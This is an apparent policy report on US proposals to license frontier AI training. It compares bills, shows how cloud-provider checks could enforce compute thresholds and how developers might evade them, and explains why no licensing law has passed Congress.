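The competitiveness argument depends on the assumptions that a license slows American companies, that foreign companies won't wait, and that a lead in AI matters a great deal for security and wealth. In its executive order of June 2026, the Trump administration credited the industry's growth to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed. In late 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by some months, so a license that delayed American companies long enough could eliminate their lead.

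How far licensing would set developers back depends on whether they need permission before training or only before release. Suppose a review takes 60 days. If developers need permission only before release, customers get each model two months late, but researchers can start on the next one in the meantime, so the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. If a developer needs permission before training and its chips sit idle during each review, it loses another two months with each model. After three models it would be six months behind its original schedule, which could be most of the lead. Applying early would avoid much of this delay, as long as the agency kept to its deadlines.

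The burden of a license also depends on its threshold. A license limited to frontier models would leave companies free to sell their previous models, which may already match the best Chinese ones. *The Once and Future Fable 5* makes a similar point about the restrictions of 2026, under which an American company producing only "Chinese-level results" could do more or less as it pleased. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would be far more burdensome, because it would eventually cover models well behind the frontier.

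Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the argument further because it can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

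Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government saw it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, delaying the release of an American model would also delay its imitators, and a license could require better checks on who opens accounts. If the other two are right, Chinese labs would keep improving while American ones waited. In either case, a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so a US license could delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly.

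Badly designed controls could also drive away researchers. Rozenshtein warns that if export law restricted access to model weights, American labs might have to exclude employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A domestic license could avoid this by requiring background checks without a nationality test.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than opponents usually make. A long wait before every training run could make the United States lose its lead, but a predictable review of a few models before release probably would not.

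### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to the companies that build frontier AI, whichever models they build. Its example law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Banking and insurance regulation often works this way because financial products change quickly, and one bad decision inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

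Critics of model thresholds point to OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Counting operations is also hard, because a law has to specify whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data, and when an updated model becomes a new one. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting but reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

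Rules that apply to companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report on new capabilities and precautions at regular intervals and before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. This would avoid disputes over whether the latest update counts as a new model.

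A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and only five to ten American firms are close enough to the frontier for this to matter. The more serious problem is that dangerous models may become cheap to build. If a company spending $20 million could build one that helped make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this.

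Deciding to regulate companies leaves open whether they need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan's options range from simple disclosure to the regime for nuclear power plants, which includes operating licenses and continuous inspections. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework already leaned toward licensing companies, as does the charter that Sanders and Casar want. The FRONTIER Act combines company and model tests but does not require a license.

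The lighter versions would address several objections to licensing. Start-ups would be exempt, developers could still publish open weights, and periodic reports would not delay releases. But the constitutional risk would remain. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that disclosure requirements may also violate the First Amendment. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's law on training data, a judge in March 2026 refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI.

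Company licensing would also simplify a supplier's job. A cloud company could check a public register for a customer before renting out chips, without working out which model each job was for. It would have more trouble telling whether a customer missing from the register needed a license, because it would know only what that customer spent with it. A developer that rented from four clouds could spend more than $1 billion in total without any of them noticing.

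## Whether checks at chip and cloud companies would enforce a license

A cloud company can search a public register in seconds to confirm that a customer has a license. It is much harder to work out whether a customer who isn't on the register needs a license. Most of the federal proposals would not require suppliers to check anything.

### The proposals side by side

The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each proposal. The last column covers only the penalty for supplying a developer that lacks a required license, not penalties for other failures such as poor customer records.

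| Proposal | Does a developer need permission before training or release? | Must suppliers identify customers? | Must they refuse an unlicensed developer? | Penalty for supplying one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Yes, at an unspecified point | No | No | None |
| Microsoft's plan (2023) | Both | Loosely | No | None |
| Commerce Department's cloud rule (proposed January 2024) | Neither | Yes, with fuller checks on foreign ones | Only foreign accounts named in an order about cyberattacks | None; fines or prison for defying an order |
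| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | Both, for high-concern models | Yes, to get a hardware permit | Only if the agency makes it a permit condition | 10 to 25 years in prison for knowingly breaking the condition |
| Romney-Reed framework (April 2024) | Release | Yes, for large purchases | No | None |
| S.5616, Romney-Reed bill (December 2024) | Neither, but officials can prohibit a release | Foreign ones | No | None |
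| Center for AI Policy bill (2025) | Release | Yes | No, since training needs no permit | None for a training run |
| S.2938, Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Neither, on the most natural reading | No | No | None |
| S.4214, data-center freeze (March 2026) | Neither, until a later law requires approval before release | No | No | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Neither | No | No | None |
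| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Neither, but large developers must register | No | Only after an emergency order about a particular model | Up to $10 million a day for helping to defy the order |
| S.5061, Warner's bill (July 2026) | Neither, but the NSA gets 21 days' access | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Both, after an initial pause | None reported | None reported | Possibly prison for helping to evade the pause |

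Only the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill both requires a license before training and provides a clear way to make suppliers enforce it, though the agency would still have to write the rule requiring them to do so. The group's 2025 version and the April 2024 framework would make suppliers identify their customers but would require a license only to release a model, so a cloud company would have no license to ask for when it rented out chips.

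### One training run

Suppose a well-funded American start-up with no revenue and no license rents 100,000 H100 chips from an American cloud company. Together the chips can perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed they would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about 29 days and cost about $139 million at $2 per chip per hour. The start-up tells the government nothing and plans to sell the finished model. Assume each proposal is in force and its agency is fully staffed.

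The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill is the only one that could stop the run on the first day. The start-up would have to register a training plan before it passed 10^24 operations, a threshold this cluster would reach in about seven hours. It would also need a permit if the model would be near the frontier. If the agency had made license checks a condition of the hardware permit, the cloud company would have to refuse the order. Otherwise the run would begin, and the agency might discover it only by comparing the cloud company's records with its own files. The start-up's managers could then face six months to a year in prison, but not the ten-year minimum, which applies to training after a permit is denied.

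Under Microsoft's plan or the April 2024 framework, a report from the cloud company could expose the run while it was under way if the company reported often enough. A monthly report might arrive just after the run had finished.

Under S.2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill, the start-up would be breaking the law during the run, but officials would have no routine way to find out. S.2938 requires a developer to join the Energy Department's testing program once it takes steps to start training. Failing to join for 29 days could cost the start-up at least $29 million, about a fifth of what it paid for the chips. The Sanders-Casar pause covers systems trained with 10^25 operations, a threshold this cluster would reach on the third day. The start-up's managers would risk up to 20 years in prison, but the new department would probably need a whistleblower to catch them.

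The FRONTIER Act would treat the start-up as a frontier developer as soon as training began, but the start-up would be too small to have to register. An emergency order could stop the run, but only after someone told the Secretary of Commerce about the run and the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

S.5616 would give officials the address of the data center, which is just large enough to count, but not the tenant's name. The start-up would have to give notice before release or it could be liable for up to $1 million a day, and the Senate text would also let the Attorney General ask a federal court to enforce the requirement. Warner's bill would likewise do nothing until 21 days before the model went on sale. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would make the start-up's conduct unlawful at some point, but it doesn't specify when or what the punishment would be.

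The remaining proposals would hardly affect the start-up. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, and the Great American AI Act draft exempts companies with $50 million or less in revenue. Sanders's freeze does not apply to existing chips. Under the Commerce Department's rule, the cloud company would check the start-up's identity but have nothing to report, because the start-up is American.

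### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for having suppliers check licenses. It compares cloud companies to airlines, which have to keep records on passengers, check their identities, and refuse to let some of them board. Cloud companies could withhold chips for any training run above a threshold until the developer proved it had the necessary approvals. These companies deal with the developer before training starts and can cut off its access later. Chip exporters have much less control. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, by Heim and Egan, points out that exporters can choose which country the chips go to first but can't directly control where the buyer sends them next.

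Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type, and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Customers can hardly falsify these records. Many cloud companies also track power use and network traffic to keep their machines running well, and a customer could disguise those patterns only by making its computing run slower and more expensive. But the company normally can't see the customer's code or data, so it can't tell what a model is learning or whether it has passed a safety test.

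Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed and the hours of use gives the most operations a customer could have performed. This upper limit will make some innocent customers look suspicious. Egan and Heim note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a developer's total use can be two to four times what its final training run takes, because the developer also runs experiments. A firm whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore appear to have passed 10^26.

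Training also leaves a recognizable pattern. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. In one line of research, software identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, using a collection of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. However, researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than real customers' work. A 5% error rate would also be a serious problem in practice. If cloud companies had 1,000 very large rentals a year and ten were frontier runs, the companies would wrongly flag about 50 customers.

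Regulators could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring anyone who wants a cluster large enough for a frontier training run to show a license or declare that they are doing something else. The cloud company would then investigate only when the declaration didn't match how the customer was using the machines. Heim and colleagues describe a similar process, in which automated checks test customers' declarations and people follow up on unclear cases.

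Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much. Frontier-scale orders usually go through a sales team, so the company knows about them in advance. For customers whose needs grow unpredictably, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. If the start-up's cluster ran at 40% of full speed, the warnings would come after about 14 and 23 days, late but still in time to stop the run.

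These checks rely mostly on records that cloud companies already keep, which should make the checks easier to defend in court. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) warns of First and Fourth Amendment problems when monitoring requires access to encrypted customer data or forces companies to build ways of decrypting it. Looking up a license requires neither. Checking whether a developer had trained its model on forbidden biological data would be much more intrusive. Some chips have secure areas that might let a customer prove it had not used such data without revealing anything else, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues considered these methods unproven in commercial use.

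Cloud companies would also need a good reason to turn away profitable customers. The start-up pays $4.8 million a day for its chips, while S.5616's maximum fine for neglecting customer records is $1 million a day. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. This suggests the first penalty doesn't have to be enormous, as long as companies believe more will follow.

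But bank supervision is expensive. In the 2024 federal budget, the Treasury unit that enforces the banking rules had $229 million and 350 staff, and American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A check limited to frontier training should cost far less because it would apply to few customers. S.5616, which covers foreign customers of every size, authorizes only $50 million.

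### When the supplier is also the developer

A license check relies on the supplier and the developer having different interests. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but Google, Meta and SpaceX do. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee is one of the world's largest AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

If the start-up owned its data center instead of renting, know-your-customer rules would not apply because there would be no customer. S.5616 would still require the owner to report the site, and the owner's name would now be a useful clue, since an AI developer with 100,000 chips is probably training a model. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would do better because its hardware permit covers the machines, whoever uses them. If the start-up hadn't finished building, Sanders's freeze would stop construction.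 At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the site would need about 125 megawatts, far above the bill's 20-megawatt threshold.

Heim and colleagues would count companies that use their own chips as compute providers, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by calling its training "internal". They warn that such a company has a strong incentive to file false reports, and suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They also raise the possibility of licensing the providers themselves. Inspections would probably provide most of the enforcement in such cases, because requiring Google to check its own license before training a model on its own chips adds very little to requiring it to have one.

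Financial ties create a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A supplier that cut off a customer of that size would lose a lot of revenue, and if it also owned shares in the customer, its investment would lose value. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep suppliers independent of their customers, and limits on partnerships where the incentive to collude is strongest.

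A supplier might also be too eager to refuse a developer. Google has supplied chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so it could benefit from delaying Anthropic's next model over a paperwork problem. A register that shows only whether a developer has a license would leave little room for this. If suppliers instead had to judge whether a developer was trustworthy, they would have much more opportunity to hurt competitors.

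### Splitting the run

The start-up could also divide the run between two cloud companies. The easier way is to train for two weeks with one company, save the half-trained model as a file, and finish with the other. Each company would see about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a duty that starts at 10^26 operations would apply to neither, though both might issue a 50% warning.

Heim and colleagues propose measuring speed as well as total operations. A cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second could pass the threshold within a month, so the law could require a license check as soon as someone rented it. To avoid the check, the start-up would have to rent smaller clusters at two sites and train on both at once. This is harder because the sites would have to keep exchanging data, and the chips might be idle much of the time.

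In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that training large models required chips in one place. If developers learned to train efficiently across many distant sites, a check based on cluster size would fail. So would S.5616's reporting duty for data centers, which covers only machines that are physically together. Cloud companies measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, which could show that outside machines were taking part in the training, but someone would still have to connect the records from all the sites.

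Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is slightly above today's best models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to keep each share below the threshold. Few companies have that much capacity to rent out. The argument is persuasive for developers at the frontier, but one that needs only slightly more than the threshold could still split its run easily, since 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes only two suppliers. As the frontier moves further past a fixed threshold, more developers will be in that position.

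Detecting a run split among suppliers requires combining their records. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing information about customers, though federal officials have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A technique called private set intersection could let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. It would be simpler for each supplier to report large rentals to the government, which could add them up.

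The start-up could make this harder by renting through two shell companies. Suppliers would then have to find out who owned each company, as banks do. Bank customers once broke up large deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime. A licensing law could similarly punish anyone who divided a training run to avoid the check, even if each part was lawful alone.

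Smaller suppliers would have to take part too, because a rule limited to the five largest owners would leave out more than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that the top frontier labs do not use much of the existing compute. An unlicensed developer could therefore look for spare chips in a large market, though the top labs' share may grow.

### Foreign customers and foreign data centers

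If a subsidiary in Singapore signed the start-up's rental contract, the know-your-customer standards would cover it, because a company organized abroad is generally a foreign person under the US Senate text of S.5616. A branch office there would be exempt, since the text defines a foreign branch of an American company as a US person. The cloud company would only have to record the subsidiary's details and report any national security concern, and it could still rent out the chips.

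The Commerce Department's rule might also require the cloud company to report the run within 15 days. If that period started when training did, the report would be due two weeks before the end of a run at 40% of full speed, but after a run at full speed had finished.

Most of these rules would not cover a foreign cloud company using its own foreign data center. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they considered enough for a large training run. Far fewer are suitable for the start-up's run, so moving it abroad would be harder than the estimate suggests. A 10-megawatt site could power only about 8,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, and at 40% of full speed those would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

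American technology companies owned most of the sites in that estimate, so Congress could reach many of them by extending a license check to those companies' data centers worldwide. Foreign governments might object, especially if the check sent their citizens' data to Washington. The European Union's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

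Such a law would not reach Chinese suppliers, but Epoch AI estimates that at least one of their major sites, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. For other countries, Heim and colleagues suggest a "club" whose members get advanced chips only if they adopt similar checks. That could work while the United States and its allies lead in making chips. It would also give excluded countries a reason to buy elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could hurt the American chip industry.

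### Staying under the threshold

The start-up's simplest option may be to use less compute. It could distill a stronger model into a smaller one or improve an existing open-weight model. If the whole project used 5 × 10^25 operations, it would take about two weeks on the rented cluster. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations might not require a license for that project, so a cloud company could check everything perfectly and still find no violation.

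Some bills partly cover models derived from existing ones. S.5616 applies to anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders extend to models distilled from a suspended one. Neither provision would cover a new model distilled from one that officials had not suspended, as long as the new model's own training stayed below the threshold.

A cloud company can measure the computing used after the main stage of training more easily than a legislator can define it. The company bills for chip-hours whether the customer is training a new model or improving an old one with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning may look partly like ordinary use, because the model produces many answers and learns from the results. A check based on the number of chips rented would therefore be more reliable than one that depended on recognizing a particular kind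 of training.

Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Epoch AI explains that they let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute or get more capabilities from the same compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two similar ones: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months (about a 2.8-fold gain a year), and a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

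MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a much higher figure by following the models that match each level of capability with the least training compute. The 60-fold estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and the median is about 16-fold. If a model takes 29 days to train on the start-up's cluster today, training it there a year from now would take about ten days if efficiency improved threefold, less than two days if it improved 16-fold, and about 12 hours if it improved 60-fold.

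Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. This figure can't be used directly to adjust a training threshold, because the price of running finished models also depends on cheaper chips and competition between companies. The price fell about 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

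The falling cost of running AI models strengthens the case for acting before a dangerous model is trained. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Once a dangerous model is that cheap to run, its users may need so little computing power that no cloud company would notice them.

How much it matters that thresholds become outdated depends on the license's purpose. A high threshold can work for years if officials want to examine each dangerous ability when it first appears, because Heim and colleagues expect new abilities to appear first in the models that use the most compute. If officials want to keep an ability away from everyone without a license, they would have to keep lowering the threshold. It would have to fall to a tenth of its level in about two years if progress is threefold a year,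 or in about seven months if it is 60-fold. The check would soon cover many ordinary customers and would no longer be low-cost.

Requiring business users to consult a registry, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, could catch some of the models that chip and cloud suppliers miss. The registry would work whichever company supplied the chips, and developers that didn't comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. It would not stop a developer from using its own model internally, or someone from using a stolen one.

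### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Cloud companies could resolve part of the disagreement by publishing how many customers rented very large clusters in the past year. If only a few dozen did, staff can review each customer by hand, and the accuracy of automated sorting hardly matters. If several thousand did, even a small error rate would create a lot of work and many unfair delays.

Regulators could learn even more from a realistic trial, in which they pay a skilled team to hide training runs at several cloud providers, using shell companies and split workloads, and count how many runs the providers find. The trial should also measure how much the disguise slows training and raises its cost. A determined developer would divide a run between two suppliers if that added 5% to the cost, but most developers would probably rather apply for a license if it doubled the cost.

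To set thresholds, researchers would need to track the least compute that can reproduce a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because progress varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

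Some evidence on whether customers would move abroad should be available after mid-February 2027, when the new export rule's grace period ends. If Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad quickly move to other suppliers, a domestic license check would probably push some developers abroad too. The comparison is imperfect because those companies, unlike American start-ups, have a government encouraging them to switch to Chinese chips.

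## Why no licensing proposal has become law

No proposal to license frontier AI has reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. Most never became bills, and the senators who turned a framework into a bill removed the license requirement. The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 appears to be the only bill introduced that would itself require frontier developers to get permission, and it was about ten weeks old by early December.

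### The legislative record

The table includes the main bills without a license, because several of them replaced a licensing plan.

| Proposal | Furthest stage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | One-page plan, September 2023 | No licensing bill followed |
| Center for AI Policy bills | Model bills, April 2024 and April 2025 | No member introduced either |
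| Romney-Reed framework | Letter to the Senate's AI working group, April 16, 2024 | Became S.5616, without the license |
| S.5616 (Romney-Reed) | Introduced December 19, 2024; Senate Commerce Committee | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| S.2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Introduced September 29, 2025; Senate Commerce Committee | Pending |
| S.4214 (data-center freeze) | Introduced March 25, 2026; Senate Commerce Committee | Pending, with a House companion, H.R.9442 |
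| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier rules moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Pending |
| S.5061 (Warner) | Senate bill, July 2026 | Pending |
| Cruz-Klobuchar bill | Private negotiations | At a standstill since September 29, 2026 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced September 23, 2026 | Pending |

The sponsors dropped the license themselves, presumably thinking that a weaker bill would win more votes, so opponents never had to vote it down. Hawley called his testing bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, but it has sat in committee for over a year, so dropping the license was not enough to get it out.

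S.5616 was introduced so late in its Congress that it could realistically serve only as a draft for the next one. Its lead sponsor, Romney, retired on the day it lapsed, so he could not reintroduce it.

The Center for AI Policy never found a sponsor for its bills and was short of money. It was appealing for donations within weeks of releasing its second bill and closed later in 2025, leaving the most detailed licensing text of the period without a full-time advocate in Washington.

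### The Senate's year of study

Licensing had its best chance in 2023. Democrats held the Senate and the White House, the conservative Republican Josh Hawley had co-written the framework with Richard Blumenthal, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were calling for licensing. A bill would also have needed Republican votes in the House, which Republicans controlled, but the Blumenthal-Hawley proposal never advanced far enough to show whether House Republicans would support it.

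One explanation is that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, kept the subject in a working group of two Democrats and two Republicans while they studied it. The group finished on May 15, 2024, after about a year, and recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it (Jalonick, 2024). Its "roadmap" proposed no specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024). It suggested subjects for the committees to work on, such as protecting children online, testing self-driving cars, and possibly banning the use of AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior.

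Schumer then met with the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the floor on subjects including biased algorithms, deepfakes and help for workers, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. By then the election was less than six months away. S.5616 appeared seven months after the roadmap, too late for Congress to act on it.

The roadmap explains the delay better than it explains the lack of a bill. Senators could still introduce licensing bills while the group was meeting, and Graham and Warren introduced one for large online platforms in July 2023. But Blumenthal and Hawley still had to settle the details that their one-page framework had left open, so Kennedy's remark that the Senate was "not nearly ready" seems to apply to them too.

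A milder idea also failed in that Congress. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) records that the Senate Commerce Committee advanced several AI bills, including ones to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, a basis in statute. The committee, chaired by Democrat Maria Cantwell, did so in July 2024, but the bills did not become law. A bill that let officials stop companies from training models had very little chance when Congress could not pass one on voluntary testing.

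### A new president and a new committee chair

After Trump took office on January 20, 2025, any licensing bill needed the signature of a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI rules, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. This mattered more than his revocation of Executive Order 14110 the same day, which ended no licensing requirement. No licensing bill has got that far, but sponsors can judge in advance whether they have the votes, and a committee chair has little reason to mark up a bill the president will probably veto.

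Ted Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee in the same month. The committee's jurisdiction covers interstate commerce, science and technology policy, so most general AI bills in the Senate go there, including S.2938 and S.4214. Cruz has not acted on either bill, and he does not have to explain why.

Cruz's chairmanship explains why particular bills did not advance after January 2025. It also gave anyone who wanted an AI law a reason to write one he might accept, which meant leaving out a license. But Cruz alone does not explain why licensing failed. Cantwell had no licensing bill to take up while she was chair, and Cruz spent part of 2026 negotiating with Klobuchar over a bill that would have let the government block some models. He also sponsored the one AI bill discussed here that became law.

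### Industry's retreat and its money

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and warned against ill-considered regulation in 2025. Its spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. Those sums are small for a company of its size, and they don't show what its lobbyists said about licensing.

Campaign money came later and in much larger amounts. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favors light national rules over differing state ones. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

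The timing suggests that money was not the main cause. The 2023 framework had stalled before most of this spending began, when the most prominent companies said they wanted a license. Lobbying better explains what happened from 2025 on, though even then companies disagreed with one another, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's chief executive was asking for a power to block dangerous models. Fear of a super PAC could also have kept members of Congress from sponsoring a licensing bill, but that is hard to prove or rule out because it would leave no trace in the record.

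The GAIN AI Act is the clearest evidence that a company can get an AI provision removed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Senate bill. Before an exporter could get a license to sell advanced AI chips to a country of concern, it would have had to certify that American buyers came first. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

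*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against Banks's bill with White House support. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The figure comes from the losing side, but if it is right, the lobbying was cheap compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia made in China in a single recent quarter from its less advanced chips alone.

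That case involved both money and presidential support, so it does not show which mattered more. A domestic license would also face both, and it would affect American developers and cloud companies as well as Nvidia.

### The preemption fight

Much of the argument in Congress since 2025 has been about whether a federal AI law should override state ones. Developers dislike following different rules in California, New York and Illinois. Many Democrats and some Republicans don't want to give up existing state laws for a federal law that may be weaker.

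Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without offering federal safety rules in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. Within days Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the administration from using federal money to carry out the order. Senators including Sanders, Welch and Chris Van Hollen joined him, as Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reported.

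The 2026 drafts offered to preempt state AI laws in return for federal audits and reports. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would also have put existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call reported that one safety group quickly complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Cruz-Klobuchar draft offered a similar trade, and talks over it failed.

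The push to preempt state AI laws has delayed federal rules, but it has also kept them under discussion, because developers who dislike regulation would otherwise have little reason to want any federal law. Still, preemption is unlikely to lead to a licensing law. A strict license might persuade Democrats to give up state laws, but most Republicans who want preemption want it because it would reduce regulation. The two sides can more easily agree on testing, audits and incident reports, which are roughly what the 2026 bills contain.

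The fight over preemption helps explain why the serious negotiations of 2026 were about powers other than licensing, but it explains little about 2023 and 2024, when preemption did not yet dominate the debate.

### Too many possible regulators

The sponsors never agreed on who should run the licensing. Some wanted a new body, and others chose the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the NSA.

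There is disagreement about which agency should issue the licenses because each candidate has drawbacks. The Energy Department's laboratories know about nuclear weapons and the NSA knows about hacking, but neither has much experience regulating ordinary companies. The Commerce Department does, but it also promotes American exports. Whichever agency was chosen, the others would defend their own programs, and another congressional committee could claim jurisdiction over the bill.

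No licensing bill is known to have failed because of disagreement over which agency should issue licenses. S.5616 and S.2938 named different departments, but both went to the same committee and neither advanced. A determined majority could have settled on an agency quickly. The disagreement more likely shows that no such majority existed, since members who don't expect a bill to pass have no need to agree on one version. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that Congress had dozens of AI bills by September 2026.

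### What happened to easier bills

Most AI bills fail, regardless of their content. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included dozens of bills in August 2026 but only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A few others had passed one chamber, including a Senate bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue and a House package on children's online safety. The failure of licensing proposals therefore needs little special explanation, and it is more useful to ask why these other bills got further.

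The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, but it lapsed on January 3, 2025, the same day as S.5616. Cruz reintroduced it that month as the new chair of the Commerce Committee. The first lady campaigned for it, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19.

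The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the licensing bill died on the same day, but only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had a sponsor who was about to chair the committee whose approval it needed. It was also much easier to support. Victims of the conduct it banned could come to Washington and describe what had happened to them, and almost nobody would publicly defend that conduct. The Act didn't delay any product or require a new agency. A licensing requirement is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, and its costs would begin as soon as it took effect.

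The Ratepayer Protection Act shows both the influence and the limits of a bill's popularity. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) described it as the first major action in Congress on the costs of the AI boom. Its lead Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, said data centers must pay for the grid upgrades they require.

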